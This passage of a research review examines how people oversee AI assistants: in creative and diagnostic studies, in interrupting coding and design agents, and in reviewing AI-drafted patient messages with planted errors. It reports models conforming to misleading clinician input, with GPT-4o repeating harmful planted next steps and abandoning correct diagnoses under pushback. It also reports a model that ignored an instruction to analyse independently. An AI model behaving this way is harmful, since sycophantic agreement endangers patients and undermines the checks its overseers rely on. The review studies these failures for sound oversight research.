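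In the replication, 640 people proposed a product for British university students that would cost less than £40, all with the same limit of 15 words, and 320 students rated the proposals. Maier and colleagues also added an iterative model-led condition, because the original model-led condition involved a single rewrite while questions and suggestions took several steps. In the new condition, participants chose one of three versions written by the model, then chose again from that version and two new ones, and could edit the result.

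| Condition | Effect on quality, first study | Effect on quality, replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-led, single rewrite | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Model-led, iterative | Not tested | 0.39 |
| Questions | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Suggestions | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Ordinary chat | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |

Questions again led to more diverse ideas (*d* = 0.39) and a stronger sense of ownership (*d* = 0.49) than the single rewrite, so the word limit cannot explain the whole difference. The diversity gap was about half as large as before, but the task had also changed, so it's unclear how much the limit had contributed. Suggestions did better this time, producing far more diverse ideas than the single rewrite (*d* = 1.04), but the ideas were still no better than those people came up with alone.

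Ideas from the iterative condition were not significantly less diverse than those from the question condition, so several rounds of choosing seem to prevent most of the convergence that a single rewrite causes. But participants felt much less ownership, scoring 1.33 standard deviations below the question group, compared with 0.49 for the single rewrite. Picking from a menu several times apparently made people more aware of how much the model had written.

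The replication also gives a reason to be cautious about the quality ratings. The student raters were less willing to buy products from the single-rewrite condition (2.24) than products by people working without AI (2.34), though Maier and colleagues did not report testing this difference. Ideas from questions and from the iterative condition scored about 2.5. Maier and colleagues write in their discussion that the single rewrite's higher quality carried over to purchase intent, but these averages contradict that claim.

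### Thinking alone before using AI

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked sixty people to find arguments for a health claim, such as that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to save at least three ideas of their own before the interface unlocked it.

| Measure | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
| --- | --- | --- |
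| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.42 | 4.40 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Belief in one's own creativity (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.30 |

The differences in similarity, autonomy, ownership and creative confidence were significant. Neither the number of ideas (*p* = 0.063) nor the diversity of each person's ideas differed significantly, although Qin and colleagues present the difference in number as a finding in their abstract.

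The similarity result is also weaker than it looks, because people in the second group wrote their first three ideas before seeing any AI text and so could not have copied it in those ideas. Having to write three ideas may also have raised the total, and the group spent about two minutes longer on the task. The study therefore supports thinking first as a way for people to keep their ideas their own and keep their sense of authorship, but it can't show that the ideas are better, because nobody rated their quality.

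*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that having people go first can lead to less creative work. In the experiment, 148 teams of three worked on a product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 minutes to select and develop the best, and 10 minutes to review. Some teams had a language model only during the search, and others only during selection. Experts rated the early-access teams' submissions 0.62 standard deviations more creative than the late-access teams', even though both groups used the model at similar rates. Late access produced no detectable improvement over having no AI.

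Huang and colleagues attribute this to the selection stage, when a team compares its options and discards most of them. Teams with early access to the model expanded their pool from about 4 ideas to about 20, then cut it to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access reached selection with a small pool and then used the model to search again. Only 5% of the text they submitted existed before selection began, compared with 71% for early-access teams. The late material was also more likely to enter the submission nearly word for word, without appearing in the team's chat.

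This last result may matter more for oversight than the creativity scores do. The late-access teams thought first and consulted the AI afterwards, but they still kept some AI text without judging it as a group, because it arrived after most of the judging was over. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because the instructions told teams that the number of proposals would count towards their score, which gave them a reason to keep late ideas without comparing them.

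Huang and colleagues argue that their results do not conflict with Qin's, since both of Qin's groups received the AI's ideas before any selection. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in task, team size and outcome. How much time people have probably matters too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays from a set of documents. Those with enough time did best when they got access to the model late, and they used it as a final check for viewpoints they had overlooked. Under time pressure, late access helped little, and people with early or continuous access did best.

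### Diagnosis with the AI first or second

Medical researchers tested the order of human and AI judgements before language models became common. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI, an image classifier, gave each finding a confidence score and a red flag if the score was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it.

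When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they decided before seeing it. Deciding first reduced agreement with both correct and incorrect advice. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues trusted the reference answers most, deciding first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. These differences are small, and with so few radiologists some may be due to chance. On findings that needed urgent care, the order made little difference to how often radiologists followed a flag.

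The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers, revising 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Once they had committed to an answer, they seem to have taken disagreement as a sign that the AI was wrong. The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so they probably dismissed a good deal of sound advice.

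Language models allowed more open-ended consultation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 through ChatGPT, without fixing whether the physician or the model went first. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Early trials of this kind have had divergent results, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, but the large gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it suggested that they were gaining little from the model's diagnostic ability.

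Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by structuring the consultation. They used the same six cases and scoring method with 70 physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise both. In one group, the doctor read the AI's analysis before giving her own. In the other, she answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and her answers into the system, and then had to either keep or revise her answers.

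| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders significantly improved on conventional resources. The difference between them was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of AI second to 7.6 points in favor of AI first. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors in the AI-second group, so some of their improvement may have come simply from looking at the case again.

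The paper's results section reports an average accuracy of 87% for the AI alone, but its abstract reports 90%, rounded up from the median of 89.5% given in the discussion. The abstract compares this median with averages for the doctors, which makes the AI's lead look bigger than it is. When averages are used for both, the AI alone is only two percentage points ahead of doctors who saw its answer first, and this lead is not statistically significant.

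Doctors in the AI-first group scored 8.9% better than those in the AI-second group (*p* = 0.026) on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. The groups also differed in how they got the comparison of the two analyses. It was optional when the AI went first but appeared automatically when the AI went second, except in about 10% of cases, where the system left it out.

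In the AI-second group, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12 (8% of the total). Doctors in the AI-first group never recorded an answer of their own, so there is no way to tell how often the AI led them away from a correct decision.

### When the system anchors on the doctor

Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but their facilitator noticed in the transcripts that it did not seem to do so. To check, the team took 29 cases from each group and counted how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the list the AI was meant to produce independently. For the AI-first group, where the prompt contained no doctor's opinion, they used the answers that doctors in the other group gave for the same case.

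All three diagnoses appeared in 3% of AI-first cases and 48% of AI-second cases. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a difference in diagnoses, although the check was not planned in advance and the sample was small, with the 3% representing one case out of 29. The instruction to ignore the doctor's answers was clearly not enough to keep the analysis independent. This might also explain some of the advantage of AI first, because doctors in that group received an analysis free of their own mistakes.

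Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, followed this up with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. No doctors took part in these main tests. The researchers added written clinical reasoning to the prompt and measured how the model's list of possible diagnoses changed:

- Expert reasoning, which included the right diagnosis, made the model list it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain is just the model repeating the expert.
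- Misleading reasoning, which left the right diagnosis out, made the model list it 5.4 points less often.

The average loss from misleading reasoning combines very different results across models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost close to zero. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it did not reason before answering and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. GPT-4o also repeated most of the harmful next steps that the researchers planted, including 78% of those that could have led to a patient's death.

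However, models that resist bad input can also resist good input. Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one every time, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so a doctor who persuades it learns almost nothing about whether she is right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering accepted a correct argument only 26% to 28% of the time and an incorrect one 6% to 7% of the time. Because they were about four times as likely to change their diagnosis when the clinician was right, their agreement was some evidence that she was.

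When the clinician's input began with a statement of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three models tested recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnosis before the doctor enters hers. Horvitz, who proposed the 1999 rule on when software should act, co-wrote this study and those led by Everett, Goh and Fogliato. The medical evidence on whether the doctor or the AI should go first comes largely from one network of researchers, so independent replications would be valuable.

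### Deciding first and then consulting

Many clinicians already make their own judgment before consulting a system. The German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically worked out their own diagnosis and then used a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Whether this order improves accuracy depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the system is right, and *d* the share in which only the doctor is right. Suppose that seeing the system's answer first makes her adopt it in an extra fraction *s* of these cases, whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy then changes by

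*s* × (*a* − *d*)

If only the system is right in 12 cases out of 100 and only the doctor is right in 6, and seeing the system's answer first leads her to adopt it in a third of each group, she gains four correct diagnoses and loses two. Anchoring has made her more accurate on average, but she is a worse check on the system because she misses two of the six system errors she would have caught by herself. As systems improve, the cases that only the system gets right increase relative to those that only the doctor gets right. The reason for having doctors decide first then becomes less about average accuracy and more about catching the system's remaining errors.

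Having the doctor decide first is also supposed to provide two independent opinions, but they are not independent if the doctor's answer goes into the prompt. To avoid this, the software can generate its analysis from the case alone, hide it until the doctor has committed to an answer, and then display both. The X-ray classifier's output was independent of the radiologists who decided first because it processed only the images. The AI's analysis was meant to be independent in the AI-second group of Everett's trial too, but this relied on an instruction in the prompt. A separate call to the model, without the doctor's answer, would have guaranteed independence.

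Independence achieves little if people then ignore the other opinion, as most of those radiologists did. The doctors in the AI-second group responded much more to the AI, and their scores on actionable decisions changed in more than 40% of cases. They received written reasons and criticism instead of a percentage, and they had to choose explicitly between revising and keeping their answers. Either feature might explain the difference, as might the open-ended cases and the more persuasive kind of AI. No one has yet tested the combination of a truly independent analysis, a prior commitment by the doctor, and a structured comparison of the two.

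"Decide first, then consult" therefore doesn't work as a general rule. It works poorly when time is short, or when the AI mainly supplies options that people still have to compare. Even for diagnosis, the results of the best available trial slightly favour showing the AI's answer first. The rule is most useful when people are responsible for catching the system's errors, provided the system has not read their answers and they have time to work through the disagreements.

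Having people decide first in a sample of cases is also useful, whatever the normal order, because it records what they would have done alone. Without that record, a hospital cannot count the decisions that the AI made worse. Based on Everett's trial, deciding first would add about one to one and a half minutes per case.

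## Interrupting and taking over while the system works

The trials in the previous section divided the work into turns, with the doctor answering before or after the model. This works when each turn takes seconds, but an AI agent may work for minutes or hours on a single instruction. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to search the records of 300 patients on the new blood-pressure tablet and draft a letter to everyone who has complained of dizziness. If the agent mistakes the tablet for a similarly named drug two minutes into a 40-minute run, a doctor who waits for her turn gets 38 minutes of useless work. She could watch the whole run, but then the agent saves her little time. She could also check on it now and then and interrupt if needed, or work alongside it by writing some of the letters herself.

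Runs this long are still unusual. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns are getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile nearly doubling between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

### What designers do while an agent works

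Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. Ten designers tried a first version of the agent, which carried out each step where they could see it but did not distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes undid their changes. Designers whose edits it undid avoided intervening again.

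The researchers then built CLEO, which keeps track of who changed what and revises its plan only when the designer's actions conflict with it or point in a new direction. Designers could talk to CLEO while it worked, edit the same elements, or press a button to stop it. Twelve professionals used it for two web-page tasks and later watched recordings of their work and explained their actions. Son and colleagues coded 255 turns, each lasting from a designer's request until the agent stopped.

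| Category | What the designer did | Share of turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observational | Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Hands-off | Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Concurrent | Worked on the canvas alongside the agent | 33.7% |
| Directive | Gave spoken guidance or a new task | 26.7% |
| Terminating | Stopped the agent before it finished | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a turn could include several categories. Designers worked alongside the agent, gave it instructions or stopped it in 115 of the 255 turns (45%). In 12 of the 18 turns that designers stopped, they had also worked alongside the agent or given it instructions, so stopping it seems to have been a last resort.

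Concurrent work took five forms:

- **Co-editing:** The designer and the agent change the same object as part of the same subtask, so they share control of it.
- **Opportunistic takeover:** The designer completes a different subtask that is still pending, while the agent keeps control of its own.
- **Artifact takeover:** The designer duplicates the agent's unfinished work and develops the copy separately.
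- **Appropriation:** The designer copies part of the agent's output into her own work.
- **Demonstration:** The designer makes a change by hand to show the agent what she wants.

The agent needs to respond differently to each, even when the designer's action looks the same. When she recolours one button, the agent should leave the others alone if she was co-editing, but perhaps recolour them too if she was demonstrating. If she builds a footer that the agent had planned to build later, the agent should drop the footer from its plan. In the doctor's case, correcting a sentence while the agent is still writing the letter is co-editing, and writing to a patient whose letter the agent has not started is an opportunistic takeover. If the agent doesn't register the takeover, the patient may get two letters.

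Son and colleagues also identified six triggers that led designers from watching to intervening.

| Trigger | Share of turns | What designers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The quality of the agent's work fell too low | 15.3% | Worked alongside, instructed or stopped it |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.3% | Instructed or stopped it |
| The designer wanted to see or use results sooner | 14.5% | Worked alongside |
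| The agent misinterpreted the task | 10.6% | Worked alongside, instructed or stopped it |
| The work was ready for fine detail | 9.8% | Worked alongside |
| The agent's unfinished work gave the designer an idea | 4.3% | Worked alongside |

Only two of the triggers for intervention, poor quality and misinterpretation, concern failures by the agent. They account for 66 of 178 occurrences (37%), counting each trigger at most once per turn. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

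Four "enabling factors" influenced what a designer did next: whether she knew what the agent was capable of, how important her own work was compared with the agent's, whether she found it easier to edit or to explain, and how she expected the agent to respond. Son and colleagues combined the triggers and factors into a decision model, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A designer who does not yet know what the agent can do watches it, often until it finishes, even if she notices a problem.
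2. A designer who does know leaves the agent alone if her own work is much more important. Otherwise she watches.
3. If a trigger occurs while she is watching, she edits when that is easier and likely to work, or gives instructions when explaining is easier and she expects the agent to understand. She stops the agent if she doesn't know how to intervene or thinks the task is beyond it. If she is busy and correcting it seems a burden, she may do nothing.
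4. As her own work progresses or the agent's task changes, she decides again whether to watch.

For oversight, the first step is the most worrying, because the people who know least about the agent's weaknesses are also reluctant to correct it. The model fits the 255 turns partly because Son and colleagues revised it until it did, and they have not tested it on new turns. Editing and instructing were also less separate than the third step implies, since 45 of the 86 turns with concurrent work included spoken instructions or new tasks. The study does not show whether intervening led to better designs.

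### Taking over midway or editing the plan

CLEO allows many kinds of intervention, while other tools rely mainly on one. *PaintCopilot* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a painting program with a mode that adds brushstrokes one at a time until the artist resumes painting or the software reaches a preset limit. Unless the artist supplies a target image, the program predicts one from the canvas and updates the prediction as the painting develops. The artist can keep, edit or paint over any stroke the software adds.

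Ten artists used PaintCopilot for two weeks. Of the seven who tried the continuous mode, four did not take over after any consistent number of strokes. The other three usually took over after 4–5, 6–10 and more than 10 strokes, respectively. The artists often responded more to what appeared on the canvas than to the number of strokes. One stopped the software after it covered details of a face, and another took over when it turned a sketch into large, blurred patches of colour. Both reacted to damage they could already see. Reacting that late is acceptable in a program with an undo button, but not when an agent sends letters to patients, because a sent letter can't be undone.

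On average, the artists rated their sense of control at 4.4 out of 7 and their sense of ownership at 4.3, but individual ratings varied widely. Wen and colleagues conclude that the artists' sense of agency depended less on how much they delegated than on whether they could keep adjusting the software's role. This fits the interviews, but the study had no comparison version without those controls, so it can't confirm that the controls made the difference.

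In *Incipit* (Liu and Zhao, 2026), a prototype for writing fiction, the writer's main opportunity to intervene comes earlier. The model first produces a blueprint with three levels: the premises and characters, the main events and character arcs, and the chapter outlines. The writer can edit every level before the model writes any scenes. At that stage she can correct a mistaken premise by changing a line or two, whereas later she might have to rewrite several chapters.

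However, her edits do not always reach the prose. The system generates scenes from a saved snapshot of the story's premises, which are propositions about life and storytelling, and does not update the snapshot when she edits the premises in the blueprint. Scene generation also leaves out her writing notes for each chapter. She may therefore think she has redirected the story when she has only changed the plan. Liu and Zhao document these gaps themselves. They have not yet run a user study, so there is no evidence on whether the blueprint helps writers.

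An editable plan helps users catch a misunderstanding before a long run, but it would not have revealed that the painting software was about to cover a face. Developers who supervise coding agents seem to exercise control both before and during a run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and keep checking it along the way. Pausing at milestones is a compromise between approving a plan and watching every step. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

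### Usage data from Claude Code

Anthropic's data cover far more people, though in less detail. Its February 2026 report examined how supervision varies with experience, measured by number of sessions. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval prompts. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

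Auto-approvals and interruptions can be observed directly in the product, but the reasons for interrupting have to be inferred. Anthropic had its model Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and group them by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Less often, users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). As in the Figma study, users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching an error.

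Anthropic's June 2026 report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern details such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

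The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. So the more people delegate, the more the agent does before their next turn, unless they interrupt.

These percentages are weak evidence of who has authority. A user who lets the agent choose commands may read each one and refuse some, or may read none. The averages also give no extra weight to important decisions, so deleting a database could count the same as naming a file. The report excludes automated use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it covers only sessions in which a person was there to make decisions.

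Anthropic is studying its own product with its own model, and outsiders cannot check the classifications against the private transcripts. Its researchers do not read the transcripts either. They compared the June classifiers with automatic records, such as whether a session changed any code, and with a stronger reference model, which agreed with them on most sessions. But Anthropic says sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. In the February study, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. If the June classifiers have a similar bias, the figures overstate how many of the decisions people make.

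The company also has a commercial interest in the interpretation. It uses the February findings to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action, which would make its agents slower to use.

### Have experienced users moved from approving to monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

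Simple arithmetic shows how much the change in approval settings would have to explain. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approval is on, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions and interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, users must interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without it:

- New users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%
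- Experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A 21-fold difference is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more often even under the same approval setting. Anthropic could test this by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approval. Those rates would also show whether the same people auto-approve and interrupt often. The published averages could also come from two groups, one that auto-approves and pays little attention and another that approves by hand and interrupts often.

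Part of the trend may come from comparing different people. The February figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the report came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred more autonomy from the start. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of activity explained 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but it matters which users stay long enough to count as experienced.

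Harder tasks could also raise the interruption rate because they need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns may also be longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. In the June data, each prompt led to about 5 actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. If people interrupted at a constant rate of 1% per action, their rate per turn would rise from about 5% to 11% without any change in how closely they watched. Expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.

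By default, Claude Code asks new users to approve each action, so some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people discovering the setting or tiring of the prompts. The decision model from the Figma study suggests another explanation for the rise in interruptions. Newcomers may watch closely but hold back until they know what the agent can do.

The biggest gap in the data is that usage logs don't show whether anyone was watching during an uninterrupted turn. Son and colleagues could tell because they had screen recordings and interviews. In their study, designers did not intervene in 140 turns, and in 76 of those (54%) they did not watch the agent at all.

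In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, and they tended to examine approval requests less closely. The survey relies on self-reports from a non-representative sample, and it did not test whether developers who gave agents more autonomy also watched them more.

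More recent figures from outside Anthropic don't show interruptions rising. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over the eight months of data, while the share of sessions in which agents wrote over 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. This does not directly contradict Anthropic's figures, because *SWE-chat* tracked the rate over calendar time instead of following users as they gained experience, and its early adopters may be unusual.

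The two datasets differ more sharply on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, so users had to start most mid-task corrections themselves.

Far more often, though, users waited until the agent had finished before objecting, even with agents that can run for an hour. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify users' prompts and found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, ten times the interruption rate. The median turn in these sessions lasted only about 20 seconds, so users usually lost little time by waiting.

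## Reviewing a finished draft

In medicine, too, the standard procedure is often for the system to write a complete reply, note or treatment plan, which a responsible person then checks and approves. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

The reviewer has to find false statements, such as a wrong dose, and notice what is missing, such as a warning to go to hospital. She also has to judge whether the reply's tone, length and urgency suit this patient.

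Omissions are probably the hardest of these problems to see. She can check a false statement against the record, but to notice an omission she has to work out what a good reply would contain, which is much of the work the draft should save her. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point about simulation studies, in which consequential errors persisted. Fluent writing may make omissions harder to notice, because a model's draft reads as complete whatever it leaves out, while a hurried colleague's draft often has visible gaps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

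Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a real case in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her clinic about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require her to adjust her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could have checked every word of the draft without thinking of that question.

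### Planted errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how often physicians catch errors in drafts like these. Their study appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts answering 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained serious errors:

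- The name of a medication had a typo.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reported that 35% to 45% sent the erroneous drafts without any edits, which is seven to nine physicians per draft. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft and left the error in, so a log of whether a reviewer edited a draft is poor evidence that she checked the medical content.

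In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The first section's invented example assumes that 2% of drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers missed two thirds of those drafts, about 1.3 in 100 replies would go out with a serious error, instead of one in 100.

The results give only weak support to the idea that omissions are especially hard to catch. Fifteen physicians missed the omission about ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed the typo, which was visible in the draft. Four errors are also too few to compare omissions with other kinds of error.

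The study also had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it cannot show how many physicians would have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway. Of the drafts, 22% contained a planted error, probably far more than clinicians would tolerate in a product they use every day. Biro and colleagues argue that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. If so, reviewers would catch even fewer errors in practice. But the patients were fictitious, and physicians may be more careful when a real child could be harmed.

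Training alone does not seem to be a sufficient remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group got the model's normal recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

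The group with normal recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial's conclusion attributes this loss to automation bias, but the trial compared physicians who got bad advice only with physicians who got sound advice. Some of the first group may have done as well as they would have alone, while the second group benefited from the model's help. Separating the two effects would take a third group without AI, or hidden suggestions like those Cusacovich and colleagues used. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that trained physicians still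 did much worse when the model was wrong.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

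Review works much better in some settings. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong, and a reviewer can check the note against a recording or their memory of the conversation. The physicians in Biro's study, by contrast, had to supply the missing diagnosis themselves. Review also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

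### Drafts in everyday use

Clinicians use few of the drafts that AI systems write for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, several of them pilots in working clinics. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use and near-universal editing across 35 studies.

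These usage figures seem more reassuring than Biro's results, but they don't measure how many serious errors were in the drafts that clinicians kept, or how many of those errors they caught. Clinicians may discard drafts because they are too long or arrive too late, and they may edit the others for tone. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, however, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, which suggests that they were checking the content.

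In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers caught only a third of these, as in Biro's study, nearly 5 in 100 replies would still pose that risk. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for any clinic.

Time savings from AI-drafted replies are small and inconsistent. One pilot covered by Hu and colleagues found no change in reading, writing or reply times, although clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion. In a randomised study, physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University did find clinicians replied about 7% faster, saving roughly 20 seconds per message, but reviewing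 and editing might offset the gain.

For the 2026 Dartmouth analysis of how much editing the drafts would need, researchers studied 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. They built a tool that compares AI drafts with physicians' real replies and used it to evaluate six language models. The drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Adapting a model to the way individual physicians write improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

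The researchers predict that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves, but they have not yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), also had clinicians write replies to test messages theme by theme, with a separate box for each part of the answer. This is a sensible way to find omissions, because an empty box is easy to see. But the comparison treats the clinician's reply as the target, so a draft can lose points for including something useful that the clinician left out. This matters little while physicians write better replies than the models, but it becomes a problem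 once they no longer do.

Newer drafting systems appear to need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages. They scored drafts from two models managed by the institution higher for quality than those from Epic, the medical records company, and expected to spend less effort editing them. The largest gains were in completeness and empathy, with smaller gains in correctness. Some raters still had concerns about clinical recommendations, so the paper keeps human review before replies are sent.

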